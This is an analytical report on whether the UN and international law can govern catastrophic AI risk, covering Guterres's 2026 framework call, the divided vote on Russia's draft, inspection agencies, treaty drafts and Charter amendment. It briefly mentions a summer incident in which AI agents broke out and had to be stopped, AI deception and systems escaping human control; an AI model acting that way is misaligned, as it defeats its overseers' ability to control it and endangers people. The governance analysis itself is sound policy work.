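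Much of the speech was about other work that is sensible for the UN to do, most of which has little to do with extinction. Guterres launched a child safety pledge under which companies would test any system that children can reach, and he repeated a request that AI companies disclose the carbon, water and land footprint of their systems. More than 20 states had nominated centres for a UN network to build AI skills in developing countries, and he promised recommendations for a global fund to pay for data, skills and computing power.

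Guterres also said that the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact "gave us the mandate" to govern AI together. The two documents do provide a mandate to study and discuss AI, but neither gave anyone the task of setting the common baselines he asked for.

### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, five weeks before the end of his term, Guterres spoke at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados. He called on member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing the risks of AI, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He suggested they start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

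Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted countries to share an understanding of emerging risks and to have credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from each other. This would restore something like the incident-sharing that the Advisory Body proposed in 2024 and the Assembly left out. Such a system would cover incidents like the summer's breakout, where other developers could learn from how people stopped the agents.

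In the reported remarks, Guterres left the hardest choices to governments. He did not say whether the framework should be a treaty or a declaration, or who would do the overseeing. In the training-run case, these choices would largely determine whether the overseers got access. If the framework were a declaration and the overseers needed an invitation, the company's government could endorse the framework and still decline to invite them. A treaty with compulsory testing would require the government to let testers in, but only if it had joined.

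The deadline is tight but not unreasonable. The consultations on priorities and the review of the Global Digital Compact both fall in 2027, so governments will already be negotiating about AI and could adopt a declaration by the deadline. A treaty would probably take longer. Someone else will also need to promote the framework, because Guterres can only advise his successor, whom states had not yet chosen when he spoke. AFP wrote that international regulation looked like "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China were competing for the lead in AI.

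Even the summit where he spoke gave much of its attention to building AI capacity in the Global South. Its closing statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in this. Participants proposed shared regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. But according to Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, they also urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control.

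### The November vote on the Russian draft

In the same week, the Assembly's Second Committee voted on a draft resolution that Russia had introduced in support of the panel and the Dialogue. The committee handles economic and development questions, and all 193 UN members sit on it. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the UN's count as 79 in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions. Russia's mission counted 42 abstentions.

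The Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026) reports that the draft affirms the UN's "central coordinating role" in the global discussion of AI and calls for technology transfer, stronger "digital sovereignty" and a narrower digital divide. The newspaper Kommersant (2026) lists the co-sponsors as Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, and quotes a clause that human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems. That clause closely follows the wording of the resolution that the United States proposed in March 2024. The draft leaves out military AI, and the accounts of it do not mention extinction or loss of control.

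Fifty-seven states voted against the draft. The United States objected that it favoured particular technologies and approaches. This objection seems to be mainly about open-source AI, since Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, acknowledged that other delegations had complained that the draft paid it too much attention. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive discussions had begun. That process is probably the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact.

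Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural, and Britain said the vote showed a lack of consensus. Some delegations had complained during the talks that Russia was opening a parallel negotiation and quoting selectively from the chairs' summary of the Geneva Dialogue. Chumakov replied that Russia had removed the most contentious passages and had not meant to split the membership. In his view, some opponents really objected to the draft's putting aid for developing countries first and to its concern about a few companies and countries controlling the technology.

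The 57 states that voted against the Russian draft do not necessarily oppose a UN role in AI. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the Assembly's appointment of the panel's members in February 2026 (AP, 2026). Both are among the 57, so the other 55 had not voted against the panel nine months before they opposed the draft. They may have disliked the draft's contents, sponsor or timing. Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably added to the opposition.

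The 79 votes in favour are also a poor measure of support for controlling dangerous AI. A government could have voted for the draft because it wanted technology and money, without wanting limits on what companies train. Mexico voted in favour but asked the others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

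The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December 2026. If members vote as they did in committee, where 79 of 136 votes (58%) were in favour, it will pass, because a resolution on development needs only a majority of those voting for or against. If the Assembly treated the subject as a matter of peace and security, the draft would need 91 of those 136 votes and would fail.

Adopting the draft resolution would change little in law. The UN can already coordinate a discussion, and the draft would give it no new power over governments or companies. A divided vote would also weaken the resolution as evidence of what states accept. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ declined to find a customary rule in a series of Assembly resolutions, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. The August 2025 resolution, adopted by consensus, is much better evidence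 that states accept a UN role, though only in studying and discussing AI.

### What the United States, Europe, China and Russia want

The American government's opposition has grown. In August 2025 the Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue by consensus in resolution 79/325. The United States did not demand a vote, though it demanded one that day on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against that text. Six months later it voted against appointing the panel's members. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", the American delegate said, according to the Inquirer, adding that authoritarian regimes might influence such bodies. She also said that Guterres had not chosen the panel transparently. He answered that the 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review by three UN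 offices and agencies.

The panel has no authority and states cede nothing to it, so the American objection makes sense only as a worry about what the panel might become. That worry has some basis, since states gradually gave the UN's human rights bodies a much more active role than those bodies originally had. But states did so by adopting new resolutions, and the Human Rights Council still cannot compel a government to act. The United States can vote against each step in any similar expansion of AI bodies, and the Assembly cannot bind it to obey a safety rule.

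The European Union voted against the Russian draft but supports the bodies the draft concerned. When the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, Denmark said on the EU's behalf that the consensus "sends a strong signal to the world" that the UN remains relevant, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The EU cares most about the panel's scientific independence and about giving companies, researchers and civil society a place in the Dialogue, so it would have reason to resist a text on the results of the first year's work that governments negotiated among themselves.

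China voices more support for the UN's role in AI than any other leading AI power. In October 2026 it released a "Xiong'an Vision" that calls for AI rules centred on the UN and for more open-source cooperation with developing countries, according to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026). Both would benefit China, because its companies publish many of the best open models and it has many friendly states in the General Assembly, where each state has one vote. This support does not mean that China would accept UN inspectors in its data centres. In the Security Council two months before the 79-57 vote, its ambassador supported public regulation of companies but did not call for an international regulator.

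Russia supports the UN as a meeting place but strongly resists outside interference. In September 2024 it tried to add a clause to the Pact for the Future restating that the UN may not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Assembly voted 143 to seven not to consider the amendment. Given that amendment, the "central coordinating role" in Russia's 2026 draft probably means that governments should discuss AI at the UN, where the United States and its allies have no majority, and then each regulate it as they see fit. In the training-run case, the company's government could accept such a role without changing anything it does.

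### What developing countries want

Developing countries have a stronger reason than the great powers to want the UN involved. The Advisory Body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including declarations by the G7 and the G20 and statements from the safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. It found that 118 countries were party to none of them. These included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the group of Western states.

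The Advisory Body also found that seven countries were party to all seven initiatives, but only G7 members could have been, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. The figure of 118 is more useful because it shows that the UN was the only one of these forums where more than half of the world's governments had any say, and an AI catastrophe would kill their people too. However, the count ends in 2024, and it records which governments took part but not what the others would have asked for.

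When developing countries have had the chance, many have asked for access to AI. In August 2025 Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a large coalition of developing countries. It called for a fair and inclusive framework that would give every country access to AI and respect national sovereignty. Iraq said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations, but that this did not mean it had given up on help with building AI capacity. Cuba made a similar case in the Second Committee in November 2026, asking for a real part in creating AI and setting its rules.

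But developing countries do not vote as one bloc. On the Russian draft, Cuba spoke in support, Mexico voted in favour with reservations, Zambia abstained and Paraguay voted no. Zambia's reason matters for UN work on extreme risks, because Resolution 79/325 gives the panel and the Dialogue no new money from the UN's budget, which is already in trouble. At the panel's launch, Guterres complained that members do not always pay in full and on time, and that until a reform the day before, the UN also had to return "unspent" funds it had never received. If poor countries cannot afford to send experts to New York in 2027, the governments that can will set most of the priorities for governing AI.

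Wider access to AI can conflict with safety, as it does with open models, but it does not always have to. At the Barbados summit, Mottley said that all countries should be able to develop and use AI as they choose, and reported that participants wanted to keep the most advanced models under human control. Developing countries might well support safety rules for those models in exchange for the computing power and training they have been asking for, but so far nobody at the UN has offered them that.

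## Which powers are missing and how law could supply them

Even if governments struck such a bargain, the UN would have nobody to check whether AI companies were following the safety rules. To manage the risk, it would need evidence that governments share, common rules, access to developers and their computing sites, a way to verify developers' claims, the power to stop a dangerous project, an emergency plan, and money. The Charter gives the UN competence over nearly all of this, at least where the states concerned consent, but no UN body has a mandate for most of it.

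| What managing the risk takes | Is the UN competent? | Who has the mandate? | Practical capacity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Yes | The scientific panel, for civilian AI | 40 experts with no right to see company files |
| Common rules | It may recommend rules or draft a treaty; only the Security Council could impose them | Nobody has the task of setting safety standards | States disagree on whether the UN should try |
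| Access to developers and computing sites | With the government's consent, or by order of the Council | Nobody | None |
| Verification | As for access | Nobody | No inspectors for AI |
| Power to stop a project | Yes, if the Council finds a threat to the peace | The Security Council | Any permanent member can veto |
| Emergency response | Yes, to coordinate and advise | Nobody, for AI | Disaster-relief staff, but no technical team |
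| Money | Yes, through members' dues | The General Assembly | Large unpaid dues and a cash shortage |

The lack of access makes several other gaps worse. The scientific panel cannot assess a system it has never seen, and nobody can verify a company's promise from outside the data centre. In the training-run case, the Security Council might have to decide whether to order a halt based on little more than the scientists' warning and the company's denial.

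The UN does best at providing shared evidence, but that depends on what its experts choose to study. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a slide presentation by the futurist Jerome Glenn (2026), quotes Bengio as saying that the panel's members worried much more about current harms and inequality than about hypothetical dangers. Bengio expected their work to mention deception by AI systems but not the loss of control that might follow. However, the July report did warn about loss of control.

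The lack of a duty to report AI emergencies is probably the easiest gap to close. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn other countries, and Swedish technicians detected the fallout two days later. That September, states adopted a convention that obliges them to report such accidents, and it came into force in October. No equivalent treaty would oblige a government to warn other countries if an advanced AI system escaped the control of a company in its territory.

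### Companies and international law

Most international law binds only states, and the company in the training-run case could not join the Charter or the human rights treaties. States have been negotiating a treaty on business and human rights since 2014 and have not finished it.

For now, the UN relies on companies' voluntary commitments. When Rhodes and Kemp surveyed catastrophic-risk governance in 2019, more than 9,500 companies had joined the UN's Global Compact, a set of principles on human rights and the environment. Rhodes and Kemp suggested using the same model to make companies aware of catastrophic risks. That might help with careless companies, but a company that thinks scientists are wrong about the risks could sign up without changing its plans.

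Treaties usually reach companies by requiring governments to regulate them. Under the nuclear liability conventions of the 1960s, for example, national law makes a reactor's operator pay for an accident even if the operator was not careless. Occasionally an international body deals with companies directly. The International Seabed Authority signs contracts with firms that want to explore the deep seabed for minerals, and each firm needs a state to sponsor it. The authority can do this because that part of the seabed belongs to no state. An AI agency could sign similar contracts with developers, but governments would first have to require developers to sign one before training models on their territory.

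### The UN's finances in 2026

Guterres warned in 2026 that the UN faced "imminent financial collapse" because members were not paying their dues, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reports that the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said on 1 July that the regular budget had no cash beyond August. The Assembly had just changed the rule on returning unspent funds, so the UN would not have to return $420 million in January 2027. Ramanathan compared the change to getting a damaged boat to the coast for repair.

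The United States paid $725 million towards the UN's regular budget in September. The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026) reports that members still owed $1.46 billion to that budget in October, with one member owing more than 90% of this amount. Including peacekeeping, the United States owed over $4 billion. Guterres proposed a budget of $3.3 billion for 2027, slightly below 2026's, and the UN Secretariat had already lost 3,116 posts, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

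An AI inspectorate as large as the one for chemical weapons would cost between 2% and 3% of the UN's regular budget. AI engineers earn more than chemists, but member states could afford the inspectorate even at several times that cost.

Funding is the greater problem. The United States is responsible for 22% of the UN's regular budget and China for 20%, according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026), and an AI inspectorate would spend most of its time on those two countries. Either could weaken the inspectorate by paying late. Licence fees from developers would make the inspectors less dependent on the two governments, but dependent on the companies instead. The Seabed Authority already charges companies for processing their applications.

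### Weak enforcement of other catastrophic risks

The same gaps exist for other dangers. Rhodes and Kemp mapped the rules on eight kinds of hazard and found that where international law covers a hazard, the institutions often lack clear means of enforcement. Their account of AI is out of date, but the comparison is still useful.

Climate change has some of the most developed institutions, yet Rhodes and Kemp judged the Paris Agreement's compliance mechanisms weak. They also noted that climate law focuses on the likely amount of warming and has no special procedure for unlikely but catastrophic warming. For solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), the closest thing to a general rule is a 2010 decision under the biodiversity convention that asks states to hold off on large projects. The decision is not binding, and the United States is not a party to the convention.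 A 1976 treaty bans environmental modification, but only for military or other hostile purposes.

Governments also do not give hazards attention in proportion to how likely they are. Rhodes and Kemp cite estimates that a super-volcanic eruption happens about once in 17,000 years and a globally catastrophic asteroid impact once in several hundred thousand. Yet states cooperate more on asteroids, and no global organisation has a mandate to manage volcanic risk. The UN's disaster-risk office mainly deals with natural disasters much smaller than either.

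This record weakens the claim that AI is uniquely hard to govern, and suggests that advocates should not expect too much from a treaty merely because it exists. The best counterexample is the ozone layer, which Rhodes and Kemp considered effectively governed. States had specific chemicals to restrict, and industry found substitutes for them, whereas the most capable AI systems have no obvious substitute.

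### Routes through the UN's existing organs

International law could supply the missing powers in five main ways, which differ greatly in how many states must agree and whom the result would bind.

| Route | Votes and consents needed | Precedent | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary body of the Assembly | A majority of members voting; two-thirds for its budget | The AI panel: 17 months from agreement in principle to the appointment of its members | No state |
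| ICJ advisory opinion | A majority of members voting to ask for it | Climate change: almost 28 months from request to opinion | Nobody, though it interprets rules that bind states |
| Framework convention with protocols | Usually consensus or two-thirds of the negotiating states, then ratification | Ozone: under four years from the convention to a protocol in force | States that join |
| Agency with its own treaty | As for a convention, then an agreement linking it to the UN | The International Atomic Energy Agency: three and a half years from proposal to founding | States that join, within the limits they accept |
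| Charter amendment | Two-thirds of all members to adopt and to ratify, including all five permanent members of the Council | Enlarging the Council: 20 months from adoption to entry into force | Every member |

The Assembly could act fastest by creating another subsidiary body under Article 22, such as an office that collects reports of AI incidents. Such a body can do useful work even when a government objects. In December 2016, after Russia had repeatedly vetoed Security Council action on Syria, the Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to set up an office to gather evidence of crimes there. Syria objected, but the investigators worked mainly with documents, videos and witnesses outside the country. An AI office could work similarly, though it would learn little about a system that existed only on a company's own computers.

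The Assembly could also ask the ICJ what states must already do about dangerous AI. It could model the request on resolution 77/276, which Vanuatu led and the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2023. In that resolution, the Assembly asked what obligations states have to protect the climate, and what legal consequences they face if they cause significant harm by what they do or fail to do. For AI, it could ask what states must do to prevent systems developed on their territory from causing grave harm to people abroad, and what legal consequences they face if they do not.

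Such a request could succeed over strong opposition. The Assembly asked for the nuclear weapons opinion in 1994 by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, so less than two-thirds of those voting for or against supported it. The Court can also answer quickly, as it did when it took seven months to answer the Assembly's question about Israel's wall.

An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice could settle whether the duty to prevent cross-border harm extends to AI, and therefore whether the government in the training-run case can still call the matter domestic. But the court can only state what the law is, and its answer may be vague. In 1996 the court could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake.

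An unfavourable answer would do more damage than a vague one. If the judges held that a disputed risk creates no duty to prevent harm, governments that wanted to avoid regulating AI would quote them. In the climate case the judges relied on decades of agreed science, so advocates would probably do better to wait for the AI panel's first full report in 2027, although the company may not wait that long.

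### A framework convention with protocols

A framework convention lets states start cooperating before they agree on everything. They first agree on aims, principles and procedures, and leave the harder commitments to later protocols that each state may join or refuse.

One of the best-known calls for such a convention at the UN comes from the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an association of former Assembly presidents. Despite its name, the Council is not a UN organ and has no powers under the Charter. It convened an expert panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. Glenn chaired the panel, and its members included Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) reports that the panel submitted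 its findings to the Assembly's president in May 2025.

The panel wanted a special session of the Assembly on AGI, an observatory to give early warnings, an international system to certify safe AGI, a framework convention, and a study of whether to create a UN agency. A special session needs the support of 97 states, a majority of members. A year later, Glenn still listed the session among ideas for discussion. He also suggested that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, write model laws for licensing AGI. This is a good idea because parliaments could adopt such laws without waiting for a treaty, and the laws would bind companies directly.

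*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, sets out a convention in more detail. The convention would aim to share the benefits of AI, reduce global risks and give all countries a part in the main decisions. Its first protocol would cover safety, and the paper lists other possible protocols on access, benefit-sharing, concentrated power and military AI.

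Under the safety protocol, a state could not allow anyone under its control to develop AI that posed an unacceptable risk to the world, unless the international community authorised it. The rules would depend on the level of risk:

| Assessed risk to global public safety | Who could develop the system |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Anyone, subject to national law |
| Manageable | Developers with a licence that meets common standards |
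| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory |
| Unacceptable | Nobody, until safety measures reduce the risk |

The protocol would also create a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, and a way to settle disputes. These would supply nearly everything the UN is missing, but they would not provide funding.

Deciding which level applies is difficult. By the standards of nuclear regulation, a 1% chance of killing everyone is unacceptable, but the company would call its risk manageable and ask for a licence. Cass-Beggs and colleagues leave the assessment to the best available science, but the company and the scientists disagree about what that science shows. The protocol would therefore need a rule for disputed estimates, such as one that bars a developer from proceeding while a substantial minority of independent assessors consider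 the risk unacceptable.

A convention may also fail to attract the states that develop advanced AI. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons less than four months after negotiations began, with one vote against and one abstention. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. A convention on AI could similarly gain 150 members without changing what happens in American or Chinese data centres.

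### An agency on the model of the IAEA

States could instead create an agency with inspectors through a separate treaty that defines its powers, and then link the agency to the UN. Article 57 of the Charter provides for such links with agencies in economic, social, cultural, educational, health and related fields. Under Article 63, the Economic and Social Council negotiates the linking agreement and the General Assembly approves it. The agreement sets out how the two organisations cooperate but does not enlarge the agency's powers.

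The usual model for an AI agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It is not strictly a specialised agency under Article 57, because it deals with security as well as energy. Its 1957 agreement with the UN lets it report to the General Assembly and, when necessary, directly to the Security Council. The same arrangement would probably suit an AI agency concerned with extinction.

The IAEA's statute lets it inspect nuclear sites and account for nuclear material, but a country that joins the agency accepts inspections only if it signs a separate agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges members without nuclear weapons to sign one that covers all their nuclear material. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme despite having such an agreement. The agency then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, and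 each state decides whether to accept it.

If inspectors find that a state has broken its agreement, the agency's board calls on the state to comply and reports the breach to the Security Council and the Assembly. The agency can withdraw its own assistance, but only the Council can order sanctions. The board reported Iran to the Council in 2006 and North Korea in 1993. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

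An AI agency could copy this structure, but its inspectors would have a harder job. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most also stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead the field, and AI may advance too quickly for any institution to keep up. Governments also have no shared experience like Hiroshima to convince them of the danger.

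Some researchers Hatz covers think inspectors could rely on monitoring the hardware. Training the most capable systems takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Mauricio Baker argues that this could make the problem no harder than those nuclear inspectors have handled successfully. However, chips are harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation, and inspectors must also learn what the chips are computing. Controls on the chips used to train a model also come too late if someone has already stolen or published its weights.

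The political difference between the IAEA and an AI agency is at least as important. The IAEA's most demanding inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI agency would have to start with the leading powers, because they have the most capable systems. The United States and China would have to accept the kind of inspections that the nuclear powers have mostly imposed on other countries.

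### A treaty that reverses the veto

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would start with the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes a systemic risk. Some models released by 2025 had already exceeded the treaty's limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

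To catch secret training, the draft would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip in 2023, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform at most 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that speed, a hidden cluster would need about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ operations, but only about a week to reach 10²². The chip limit would therefore be a decent obstacle to secret runs of the forbidden size but a poor one to smaller runs without approval. Because better training methods would make small runs more dangerous over time, the draft also restricts some AI research.

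The United States and China would form the treaty's first executive council, and each could veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff. A veto in the Security Council can protect a company, but the draft treaty's rules for new training runs have nearly the opposite effect. A run that needs approval can start only if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both agree in writing, so either country can stop the other's run by refusing. The company's new system would be well above the ban's threshold, so the treaty would prohibit it without anyone having to settle whether the risk was really 1%.

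The draft is weaker once a run has started. If inspectors approved a run and the technical staff later ordered a pause, the company's home government might be able to veto the order, provided it sat on the executive council.

Scher and colleagues would also let the parties disrupt superintelligence projects elsewhere. If that meant bombing a data centre in a country outside the treaty, the parties would need the Security Council's authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence, because Article 2(4) of the Charter otherwise forbids the use of force. Self-defence generally requires an armed attack. A treaty written outside the UN would therefore still depend on the Charter for its harshest measure.

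Governments would also want to know how they could leave an agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specified when its restrictions should end because the danger had passed. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty with no exit clause unless all the parties agree, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. Finke recommends restrictions for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing them. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw earlier with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest large AI data centre took to build.

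The exit clause might persuade a hesitant government to join, but it would also let the government in the training-run case give notice and start training four months later. The notice would at least give other governments a warning, which existing law does not guarantee them.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Glenn mentions that the lawyer José Villalobos is leading work on another draft, for a UN treaty, at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. Villalobos also sat on the former presidents' panel.

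### Amending the Charter

Of the five routes, only amendment could bind a state that rejected the change. Under Article 108, an amendment binds every member once two-thirds of them (129 states) have voted to adopt it and two-thirds, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified it. An amendment could create an organ with the power to license large training runs and shut down any it refused to license.

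Members have amended the Charter only three times, and the last amendment came into force in 1973. All three concerned the size of the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council, or voting rules that depended on that size. Great powers sometimes ratify amendments they did not support at first. When the Assembly voted in December 1963 to enlarge the Security Council, France and the Soviet Union voted against and Britain and the United States abstained, but all four had ratified the change by the end of August 1965.

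But that amendment left the permanent members' vetoes intact, whereas an AI organ would have power over their own companies. Amending the Charter is also harder than passing a Council resolution, because every permanent member must ratify an amendment but can let a resolution pass by abstaining. If the United States and China were both willing to ratify an amendment creating an AI organ, they could get most of the same protection much sooner from a treaty.

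### Acting outside the UN

Governments are already making smaller arrangements. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call has one advantage over a UN treaty because companies made the promises themselves, but "where appropriate" would give the company in the training-run case an easy way to avoid a test.

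The US–China arrangement on AI incidents includes the two governments missing from Paris. The United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable agreement on nuclear accidents in 1971, during their arms race, and promised to notify each other at once of any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. Such arrangements can keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. However, they are mainly useful after something has gone wrong, so they would not help if a system escaped and killed everyone.

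China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. The proposal emphasized sharing technology and closing the gap between rich and poor countries, so it may appeal to many governments in the Group of 77. Members could later link the organization to the UN under Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter. Unless the United States joined, though, the organization could not inspect the country with most of the world's AI computing power.

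The best argument for starting with the United States and China is that they could agree quickly, since each needs to persuade only the other. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only these two countries paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

Those two years would be very valuable, but states took longer than that to found the IAEA and to bring the first ozone protocol into force. Negotiations with other countries would therefore have to begin at about the same time as the pause. The two powers would need help from some of those countries from the start anyway, to control the supply of advanced chips.

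Legitimacy has practical value too. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw it as a way to preserve American dominance, according to a study in Hatz's review. Countries that had no part in writing an AI agreement could make the same complaint about the United States and China. They would then have less reason to report smuggled chips or turn away a developer who wanted to move to their territory.

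The Non-Proliferation Treaty combined the two approaches. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva. Other states won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The General Assembly commended the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to four, with 21 abstentions, and it came into force in 1970. The United States and China could likewise write the core of an AI treaty and bring it to the Assembly, where developing countries could bargain for computing power and a share in decisions.

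The superpowers cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty because each was vulnerable to the other and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. According to the same study, a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers see restraint as in their common interest. Even with the superpowers' support, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the nuclear treaty and acquired nuclear weapons. The world has survived those exceptions so far, but a single exception to an AI treaty could be fatal if one uncontrolled system is enough to kill everyone.
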